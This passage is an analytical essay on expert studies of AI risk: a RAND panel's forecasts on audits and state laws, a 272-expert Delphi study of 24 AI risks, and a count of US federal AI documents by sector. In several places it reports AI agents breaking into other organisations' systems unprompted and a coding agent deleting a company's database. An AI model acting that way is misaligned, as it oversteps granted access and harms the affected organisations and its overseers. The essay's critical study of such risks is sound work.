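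The panel's forecast about Washington has been tested less. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to act but created no federal safeguard. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. These events are consistent with the panel's pessimism, but two years without a comprehensive federal law can't show whether a pessimistic or an optimistic estimate is better, because both make a law unlikely so soon. If the chance of such a law within ten years were 30 percent, spread evenly over the period, the chance of none in the first two years would be 93 percent. If the ten-year chance were 5 percent, that figure would be 99 percent.

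Illinois's SB 315 bears more directly on the ranking because it concerns annual audits. A vote for such a bill shows that mandatory audits are politically feasible in one state, which would count against a general rating of "infeasible" but would not refute the forecast about the federal government. State audits might make that forecast less important, since a company is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois, so an audit for that state would examine the same model that everybody else uses.

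Enforcement would be a better test of feasibility. Officials in Illinois would need to see whether companies can find auditors who don't depend on them for most of their income, and whether those auditors get enough access to the models to find anything. Audits could also be too infrequent. If a company releases a major model every four months and the auditor examines one a year, two out of three go unexamined. An audit of the company's safety procedures would avoid this gap but reveal less about any particular model.

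Two California bills introduced in 2025 show how legislators can try to change which AI safeguards are feasible. One of them, SB 813, would as introduced have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification was to be voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. RAND's panel tended to prefer this kind of incentive, and the bill added an outside check. However, developers might seek out the most lenient certifier and then be harder to sue, which could leave the public worse off if the state approved certifiers carelessly.

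In its original form, AB 1405 would have required the state to keep a public register of auditors and give people a way to report auditor misconduct. A register does not force any developer to commission an audit, so it should meet less resistance than a mandate. It could also remove one reason for calling a mandate infeasible, because legislators would know how many auditors there were and which had attracted complaints. A panel might therefore rate mandatory audits quite differently once such a register existed, even if its earlier rating was right at the time.

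In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump that covers internal controls and an outside auditor. This is close to the combination the panel favoured most. Audits thus reached the national level, but without the legal force that the panel thought infeasible. The accord fits less well with the panel's view that progress would come mainly from the states and private bodies, because the President signed it himself. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Nobody can show that the break-ins led to the accord, but the panel was questioned in early 2025 and could not have taken them into account.

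The accord is weaker evidence than SB 53 about whether the obstacle to mandatory audits was real, because RAND's report was already public by the time of the accord. Officials who had read that mandates were hopeless might have settled for a voluntary agreement they would otherwise have thought too weak. More likely, the companies and the President preferred a voluntary agreement anyway, since Trump had opposed strict AI rules long before the report appeared.

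The public also cannot learn much from a company's signature about how an audit will work. A company that chooses its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees and keep the findings to itself, and under a voluntary accord no court will stop it. The first serious test of the agreement will come when an auditor objects to a model a company is about to release.

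## How 272 experts ranked AI risks: the MIT and Queensland study, 2025–2026

RAND asked its panel how to make an AI catastrophe less likely, but not how likely one was or what form it might take. In the autumn of 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues put those questions to a much larger panel of 272 specialists. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk if companies and governments carried on as they were, and the average estimate was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24.

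The core team of five worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia. They also asked who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. The study therefore covers two parts of readiness: knowing the danger and assigning duties. It leaves out legal powers, workable measures and the capacity to enforce them.

### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants in four ways: they emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public sign-up form, and used professional networks. They tracked responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 percent) completed the survey. If all 163 were among the final 272, the other 109 came through the form or the networks. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on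 AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

Panelists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, think tank or government agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers checked this with screening questions, and 84 percent of the panel met both conditions. Panelists then named the risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Panelists claimed expertise 2,296 times, an average of more than eight risks each. Few people can be specialists in eight subjects, and RAND researchers had already found in experiments that self-rated competence was a poor guide to which individuals were accurate.

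Of the panelists who gave their location, 79 percent were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa. Of the 227 who described their employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, so the panel included very few of the people who build the most advanced models or would have to regulate them.

### A hundred points to divide

The list of risks came from a classification by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who had sorted the risks in existing frameworks into seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI safety. The core researchers chose it because they thought it was the most comprehensive available, but at least four of the five had worked on it, so they were not neutral judges.

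The researchers defined five levels of harm in ten areas, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | No more than minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | None, but some injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
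| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, panelists divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was. Suppose an expert gave 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 35 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. Her probability of catastrophe would be 15 percent, and her average severity would be 3.45 on the scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then averaged both figures across the panel. This format let panelists show how unsure they were, which Dalkey's students could not do with a single number.

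Like Jillson's averages, the average severity treats the steps between levels as equal, so it is much less useful than the probability of catastrophe. A risk that is certain to kill fifty people has the same average severity, 3, as a risk with an even chance of killing nobody or two million people.

Each panelist divided the points twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that panelists may have imagined different policies as a result. One panelist attributed much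 of the benefit to slower AI progress and rules that force laboratories to adopt basic security. Another thought the words "cost-effective" ruled out the kind of safety spending that the nuclear industry accepts.

### What panelists read between rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panelists (79 percent) completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers showed panelists charts of the group's ratings, the written comments and a summary of those comments. A language model wrote the summaries shown in the supplement.

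A model could misrepresent a comment or leave out a minority's argument, but these panelists could check the summary against the originals. Some also responded to each other's arguments. The summary on misaligned AI included the view of some experts that AI has no goals of its own. One panelist quoted this and replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database during a task has in effect pursued a goal that conflicts with its user's, whatever one believes about its mind.

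The paper and its supplement don't report how much the panel's answers changed overall between rounds, and contain only individual remarks. One panelist raised the vulnerability of schools to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's comments. Another rated competitive dynamics as more severe after deciding that many disasters could begin with companies cutting corners. Others said they were keeping their answers, including one who thought the rest of the panel underestimated fraud in the property market. These remarks can't show how common revision was, because the researchers chose them for being clear and representative of the arguments.

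The questionnaire also made it easy for panelists to keep their earlier answers, because it filled them in automatically. The paper's supplement illustrates feedback on vulnerability in rounds 2 and 3 but feedback on severity only in round 3, so panelists may have had only one chance to change their probabilities after seeing that feedback. The paper doesn't show whether three rounds gave a different result from a single poll, but Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check by comparing the first and last answers of the 214 people who stayed.

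### The leading risks

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
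| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system with the wrong goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

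The order of the five means very little, since their average severities differ by at most 0.05 points and their intervals overlap. The intervals show roughly how much the average might vary if the researchers drew another panel from similar people. The true probability could lie outside them, because the panelists may share the same errors.

These averages may also hide a split. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent and the other 20 put it at 85 percent, the average is 21 percent, which nobody believes, and the median is 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that their panelists disagreed sharply about how many points catastrophe deserved. Medians beside the averages would have shown how much a worried minority affected the result, as they do for Lugar's poll.

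With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralisation. Competitive dynamics had one of the largest falls, from about 17 percent to 7. Saeri and colleagues suggest that large falls may reflect risks that are easier to reduce, measures already under way, or higher starting figures. Higher starting figures can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics lost more than half of its original probability, while dangerous capabilities, which started higher, lost less than half.

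One panelist thought companies could calm the race fairly easily, for instance by forming a mutual insurer through which they would police one another. But the scenario may also have assumed away part of the problem, because if every company and government makes a sensible effort on safety, they have already stopped racing to some extent. In that case, the fall to 7 percent shows how much the panel thought cooperation would help, not how easy it would be to achieve.

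The 12 percent chance given to an environmental catastrophe, even with mitigations, is the hardest figure to believe. The study defines such a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of a continent or worse. All the world's data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI, used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. They could add to climate change and strain local water supplies by 2030, but 12 percent seems far too high for continental devastation. Perhaps the panelists were thinking of financial losses, or of climate change as a whole rather than AI's contribution to it. Only 34 people rated this risk, so a few very high answers would also have had a large effect on the result.

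One question showed all the panelists all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 27 percent, power centralisation by 24 percent and disinformation by 22 percent. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so even the most common choice had only about twice the support expected by chance. The question is still a useful check on specialists who may exaggerate the importance of their own subjects. Weapons, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation ranked high both as top concerns and by severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

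### Round numbers and equal shares

Saeri and colleagues report that even with mitigations, all 24 risks had at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One of the 24 is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The researchers left it out of their main charts because the severity scale covered harm to people and panelists interpreted the question differently. One panelist thought it more than 99.999 percent likely that the risk was nothing. For the same reasons, the claim about all 24 risks should leave it out too.

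The question's format may also partly explain the 5 percent minimum for the other 23 risks. People who divide probability among categories tend to lean towards equal shares, which psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels, an expert who had no idea and spread her points evenly would give 20 points to catastrophe, and the highest figure in the study is barely above that, at 21.5 percent. The panelists did not simply spread their points evenly, since many of the averages are much lower and the leading risks have an average severity well above the 3 that an even spread would produce. But the format could still account for some of the points on catastrophe.

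People also like round numbers. Someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely may enter 5 when she means 0.1, because 5 looks small beside 100. One panelist noticed that opinions seemed to shift by about five points between the two scenarios, and asked how much of that shift was cognitive bias.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that framing can affect such estimates, and describe their figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They could test the effect of the layout by giving half of a new panel the original scale and the other half a scale that splits catastrophe into two levels, one for up to 100 million deaths and one for more. If the second group put noticeably more points on the two levels combined than the first group put on the single level, part of the original figure was an artefact of the layout.

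### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to the risks and their responsibility for addressing them. It judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use AI) to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible. Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors", including governments, regulators and standards bodies, received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. The panel rated companies that provide computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues describe those companies' responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

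Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90 percent of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60 percent falling exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent, and the charts mention only the first condition. By whichever rule they used, the panel reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable" and 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

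That may be true, but the contrast depends partly on the rule. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the panel must have answered 5, so a requirement that more than 50 percent choose the median is almost always met. When the median is 3, answers can fall on both sides, and far fewer than half may be exactly 3. A requirement that answers fall within one point of the median has the opposite effect, because it allows three ratings around a median of 3 but only two around a median of 5. If the researchers applied only this second requirement, the contrast is good evidence that opinions differed more in the middle of the scale. If they also required a share of answers to match the median, part of the contrast results from the rule itself.

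Saeri and colleagues argue that AI developers have too little reason to be careful because the people vulnerable to AI risks are not the ones responsible for addressing them. They also point out that this division is normal elsewhere. Passengers are the most likely to die in a plane crash, while engineers, airlines and regulators are responsible for preventing one, and nobody would want to make passengers responsible instead. Airlines have reasons to take care because they face inspections, lawsuits and the loss of customers. Saeri and colleagues argue that comparable pressures on AI developers are weak or missing.

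This argument is persuasive, but it comes from economics, not the panel. The ratings show who the experts think should act. Because the researchers did not ask about voluntary and compulsory measures, the ratings cannot show whether a developer would act without a law. The researchers acknowledge that they also did not ask which safeguards would work or what these would cost. RAND did ask its panel about measures, and the panel thought mandatory audits and standards were among the least promising. Together, the two studies suggest that experts want governments to take responsibility but doubt that they will do so through binding rules.

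"Responsibility" combined three things in one rating: who ought to take the lead, who has the skills and resources, and whose actions contribute to the harm. A user who asks a chatbot to write a scam email contributes a great deal to the harm but can do nothing about other scammers. A regulator may have a duty to act but no engineers to help it do so. One panelist rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for fraud because a judge is not responsible for crimes as a criminal is. Other panelists could have agreed with him about every fact and still given regulators a 5. Jillson's definition of feasibility in the 1970s had the same fault.

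The groups were also too broad to show who should do what. A legislature that learns that "governance actors" are responsible still doesn't know whether to act itself, instruct a regulator or wait for a standards body. Several panelists said the main responsibility for privacy, security or false information lies with whoever deploys a model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop models and offer them to the public, so some of the ratings for "developers" may reflect their role as deployers.

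The same problem affects the ratings of industries. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors, and accommodation and food services among the least vulnerable. But the accommodation and food category also included civic and religious organisations. One panelist recalled the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. A charity looking up its sector would find a low rating that mostly reflects hotels and restaurants.

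### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one area of harm. The financial threshold was a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005 and less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. A million deaths would be far worse. At $10 million per life, a little less than American regulators have used in recent years, they would equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A reader who hears of a "10 percent chance of catastrophe" will probably imagine the deaths, even though the expert who gave that estimate may have been thinking of the financial loss.

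One panelist showed how easily AI could reach the threshold. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in wages. AI could reach the threshold even while making most people richer, because the scale counts only losses.

The scale also has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot with six experts, Saeri and colleagues learned that their original threshold for catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. A sixth level would have closed the gap, but they thought it would overburden the panelists. They could also have closed it without adding a level by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

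The gap matters most for fraud and cyberattacks, where current losses may fall inside it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that losses will fall between $10 billion and $100 billion and a 5 percent chance that they will be higher. Her probability of catastrophe is 25 percent if she rounds losses in the gap up to the catastrophic level, but only 5 percent if she rounds them down. One panelist asked the researchers which level to choose in such a case.

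Some published comments suggest a more basic confusion. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks, discrimination and false information all treat a loss of about $20 billion as the threshold for catastrophe, and most refer to losses per year. The threshold in the published scale is five times as high, and it is unclear whether it applies to annual losses or to the total over the five years. One person may have written all these comments, and one person would have had little effect on the averages. But other panelists may have misread the scale without leaving a comment that showed it.

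Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels are not equivalent across areas of harm, and that a permanent global dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They used the best scale they could find and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. Asking about deaths and money in separate questions would be a simpler improvement. The result would be less striking, but a health ministry could use the answers about deaths and a finance ministry the answers about money.

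### Eighteen risks or fewer

The 18 risks overlap. If a company rushes out a model because a rival is ahead, the regulator fails to notice, and a terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon, the catastrophe could fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI-assisted biological weapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings. In an article by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, Slattery called the competitive race "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

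For this reason, nobody can add the probabilities or combine them as if they were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the combined probability. They could have assessed it with one more question, about the chance that AI causes any catastrophe by 2030. The answer would probably have been more useful to a government than the count of 18.

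Panelists treated the overlap between risks differently. One gave lack of transparency a low probability because its harms would be counted under other risks. Another put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent because it leads to other harms. If panelists differ in this way, an average for governance failure mixes judgements about how dangerous it is with judgements about which risk the harm should be counted under.

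### Specialists and forecasters

People with a record of accurate forecasting give much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked about a catastrophe from AI by 2030, and the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. They add that the comparison is difficult because the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while theirs was one million deaths or an equivalent harm in another area. They defend their choice of specialists by arguing that a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

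In the tournament, estimates depended on who was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. The superforecasters gave the estimate of 0.01 percent, and the AI specialists gave the estimate of 0.35 percent, which is 35 times as high. Saeri and colleagues also cite the tournament's forecasters for a 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century, but that was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, about an eighth as high.

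If the same ratio of eight applied to the MIT and Queensland study, superforecasters would have put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 2.7 percent, compared with the experts' 21.5 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because the two groups might differ less about a loss of $100 billion, for which earlier disasters offer some guide, than about human extinction.

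The tournament's superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI systems about a 2 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave them about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still misjudge how much harm it will do, because the harm also depends on what attackers want and how well governments and companies defend themselves.

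Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because an estimate of 20 percent would agree with one of 2 percent by that standard. They cite a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about an AI incident that causes 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of theirs, and its financial threshold is twice theirs.

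Even a tenfold error in the panel's estimate might not change what a government should do. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing guidelines for American dams. That chance is about 2 percent a year. The federal Bureau of Reclamation looks for ways to reduce the risk from a dam when its chance of failure is above roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. If the panel's figure were ten times too high, the annual chance would still be about twenty times that level. The argument is strong for catastrophes that kill people but much weaker for financial losses, which societies accept more readily when the same technology also brings large gains.

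### Panelists as authors and a bank as funder

The paper has 188 named authors. Five ran the study, and many of the other 183 were panelists. As with Lazarus's COVID-19 panel, the prospect of credit probably helped to limit dropouts. But crediting panelists also means that many of the specialists best placed to criticise the study are among its authors. Saeri and colleagues reply that they collected the answers anonymously and reported them only as totals, and that nobody with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis. That answers the worry that an author might have adjusted the results to suit an employer, but it doesn't make independent reviewers easier to find.

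The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. But two of the authors list the bank as their employer, and the paper credits everyone outside the core team with investigation and reviewing and editing the text. Two people could hardly have changed the averages of a panel of 272, but the statement would be clearer if Saeri and colleagues explained what those two did.

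A bank has no obvious reason to want a high figure for biological weapons. It has more interest in how the study divides responsibility, because banks mostly use other companies' models and a finding that developers are primarily responsible suits them. Nothing suggests that the bank pushed for this result, and Saeri and colleagues also support it with arguments unrelated to banks. Readers could judge the bank's influence more easily if the researchers published its comments on the design.

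### How others passed the results on

The paper includes most of these qualifications, but the researchers' summary for the public, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes fewer. Its headline states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe, as if someone had measured it. The summary then attributes the figure to experts' judgement but omits the warning that it is not a calibrated frequency. It also attributes three policy implications to the experts, including stronger rules and international coordination, although in the paper these are the researchers' conclusions from the ratings.

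The panelists divided points among all five levels, so a bar of 21 percent in the interactive charts means that the experts gave catastrophe an average of 21 points. *Delphi findings*, MIT's guide to the charts, instead describes the bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". A reader could easily conclude that a fifth of the panel expects a catastrophe and the rest do not.

Trade publications went a little further. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* offers a "structural reason" why environmental harm stays above 10 percent with mitigations, treating a number that 34 people guessed as an established fact. Airia's *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* recommends the sector ratings to companies as a "research-backed basis" for deciding which risks to examine first. A bank or broadcaster could reasonably use the ratings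 this way, provided it also examines its own systems.

Slattery (2026) announced the study on 11 June in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are particularly interested in catastrophic risks. The post also appeared on the related forum LessWrong, where it drew no comments. Much of the most useful criticism comes from the panelists, who questioned the financial threshold, the definition of vulnerability and the meaning of "cost-effective" while filling in the questionnaire.

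### Before the break-ins of 2026

The panel gave its last answers in November 2025, about seven months before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal and eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One panelist had doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals, and thought laboratories would keep any such system private. Another had warned that if one or two hundred agents were linked, "no one would know what was going on".

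The panelists might answer quite differently now, but their estimates would not necessarily be higher. The break-ins showed that agents will attack real systems without being told to, which should raise most people's estimates for dangerous capabilities and misalignment. But the known harm was far short of a catastrophe, and an expert who had expected the first such incident to be a disaster might lower her estimates. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the questions as AI develops. If they asked the same people, they could see whether the incidents had raised or lowered each expert's estimates.

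Events up to 2030 will not clearly show whether the 2025 estimates were right. The business-as-usual estimates assume no new measures against AI risks, but California enacted its law on frontier models during the month of the first round, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers the following August. If no catastrophe occurs, panelists can disagree about whether these measures prevented one or the danger was always smaller than estimated. A panel that also forecast smaller events, such as the number of AI incidents costing more than $100 million in 2027, could check those forecasts within two years.

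## Where expert concern and United States federal rules do not match

Saeri and colleagues' panel rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each of 24 AI risks, but the ratings don't show whether any government has responded. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, counted how many of 684 federal documents on AI dealt with each risk and sector. The gap between a sector's vulnerability ratings and how often documents mention it was widest for finance and insurance. The panel's median rating for that sector was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the documents mention it.

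### How a language model read the documents

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs at Georgetown University. Hung and colleagues used federal documents whose last major step, such as introduction or enactment, came between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A bill that Congress never passed counts as much as a law in force, so some of the 684 documents are not binding. Hung and colleagues therefore describe what they measured as mainly "documentary attention".

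Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored each document from 1 to 3 for every risk and every sector. A 1 means no mention, and a 2 means a mention of at most a few sentences, with little or no detail on what anyone should do. A 3 means "good coverage", with explicit measures or obligations. For example, a bill whose preamble warned of AI scams would get a 2 for fraud. It would get a 3 if it also required banks to phone customers before releasing large transfers and described the procedure.

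Researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A test that small shows little about how well a model handles rare subjects. For example, only nine of the 684 documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, so a random sample of six would have about an 8 percent chance of including at least one.

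According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sectors Covered*, the model also tends to record coverage when a document merely contains the language of governance. When the group published its *MIT AI Governance Map*, it had not finished a systematic validation and was relying on spot-checks. If the model overstates coverage equally for every sector, the true coverage is thinner than reported but the ranking holds. However, it may overstate coverage most for public administration, because documents full of governance language usually name government agencies.

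### Finance and fraud, step by step

The panel's median rating of finance's vulnerability to fraud was 5, the maximum. Hung and colleagues convert ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so finance scores 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, 20 percent (about 32) also mention finance. The gap between vulnerability and attention is therefore 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

A second score also includes the level of detail. Suppose 30 percent of the documents that mention both fraud and finance give good coverage. Hung and colleagues set a floor of 0.1 to give brief mentions a little credit, which turns the 30 percent into 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37. They multiply this by the share of documents, 0.20, and take the square root. Coverage is therefore √(0.20 × 0.37), or about 0.27, and the gap is 1 − 0.27, or 0.73.

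The gap shrank even though the new information is that most of the documents lack detail. This is because the square root always lies between the two figures it combines, and here the figure for detail was the higher one. It makes sense to compare finance with other sectors on either score, but not to compare its first score with its second.

To get a single figure for each sector, Hung and colleagues square the gaps for all 24 risks, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector whose coverage exceeds its vulnerability by 0.3 on every risk gets the same figure as one whose coverage falls short by 0.3 on every risk. The medians are also coarse. If 51 of 100 experts answer 5 and the rest answer 4, the sector scores 1, but if two of the 51 switch to 4, it scores 0.75.

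A sector with the maximum rating would also have a gap of zero only if every document on the risk mentioned it, which is an unrealistically high standard. A bill on scam calls, for example, might regulate telephone companies without needing to mention banks. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most gaps are positive because of how they are calculated, and that the scores serve only to rank the sectors.

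The paper's appendix prints the description of fraud beside the label for weapons and cyberattacks, and vice versa. If the error is only in the table, it does not affect this example. But if the model used the swapped descriptions, the 160 documents are really about weapons and cyberattacks, and it is less surprising that so few mention banks.

Finance's position at the top doesn't depend on this one pair. In each of the seven broad groups of risks, fewer than 30 percent of the documents mention the sector. Finance also stays first on the attention score when Hung and colleagues leave out the welfare of AI systems, which no document mentions.

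### The largest gaps

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 36 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 67 |
| Information | 310 (45%) | 139 |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 269 |
| National security | 415 (61%) | 282 |

Finance and health care have the largest gaps on the score that includes detail. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps on attention alone, partly because the panel considered it less vulnerable, with a median rating above 4 for only three risks. It also gets a lot of coverage, probably because the government can regulate itself more easily than it can regulate others. A president can order federal agencies to test their AI systems, but usually needs Congress to impose a similar duty on hospitals.

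Even a well-covered sector can have gaps on particular risks. The panel agreed that national security was extremely vulnerable to false information, but only 44 percent of the documents on that risk mention national security. Some documents may be missing because they are classified.

Hung and colleagues compared documents with the panel's ratings of sectors but not with its estimates of catastrophe. Their counts also allow the second comparison, which shows a larger mismatch. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity in the Delphi study.

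| Risk | Panel's average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Only 3 percent of the documents mention power centralisation, although the panel chose it as a top concern more often than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. By contrast, 332 documents mention security flaws in AI systems, more than mention any other risk. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit an established regulatory category, and that questions about who gains and who loses are harder to agree on.

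*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another explanation for a similar pattern in a different set of frameworks. It argues that AI companies make commitments on safe deployment because these help them keep growing, but that no company will write binding rules about its own market power. This is plausible for voluntary commitments, though it explains less about federal documents, which companies can lobby over but do not write.

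The count for competitive dynamics is probably too high. A bill that urges the United States to beat China in AI treats competition as a goal, so the scoring rules should exclude it unless it also describes the danger of a race. A model that tends to overcount coverage could easily include it anyway. Only 41 of the 251 documents contain detailed measures against the risk.

### Coverage as a measure of readiness

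The mapping study comes closer to measuring readiness than the ratings alone because it adds evidence that others can check. A legislator who reads that finance is "extremely vulnerable" learns that experts are worried. If she also knows that 57 of the 93 documents on finance contain little detail, she can read the other 36 to find out what they require and of whom. Good coverage is therefore some evidence that duties have been assigned and that officials have at least described measures, which are two parts of readiness.

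The score is much weaker evidence of the other parts of readiness. An agency with a detailed rule to enforce would get the same score whether it had no inspectors or two hundred. GALA's *Notebook From Paris* (2026) quotes an unnamed panelist at an OECD meeting in Paris as saying that "New consumer rights are worth little if they cannot be enforced". The pandemic had already shown, in the case of the health security scores, that a government may fail to use a capacity it has.

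Even some documents that assign a task omit what officials would need to carry it out. Hung and colleagues found some that call for a plan to monitor security flaws but give no criteria for judging the result. Others call for departments to coordinate but don't specify which one is in charge.

The low score for finance may also exaggerate the problem, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that never mention AI, such as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief uses an AI tool to break into a customer's account and move her money, the Act generally limits her loss, provided she reports it promptly. But if the thief uses a clone of her son's voice to persuade her to send the money herself, the Act usually doesn't help, because she authorised the transfer. The Act therefore covers part of the risk, but a count of AI documents doesn't show which part.

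The ratings are also ambiguous, because some panelists may have rated how exposed banks would be without any protection, and others how exposed they remain under existing law. If most rated exposure under existing law, a rating of 5 means that banking law isn't enough, and the gap in AI documents is a serious warning. But if most rated exposure without protection, the gap may be harmless. The panel was also international, so its members were not rating American banks in particular.

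Hung and colleagues warn that new rules can take too long, and note that some of the laws took up to 664 days to pass. But the 664-day figure is poor evidence about urgent safeguards because it comes from a flood monitoring law with a section on research fellowships at the National Weather Service.

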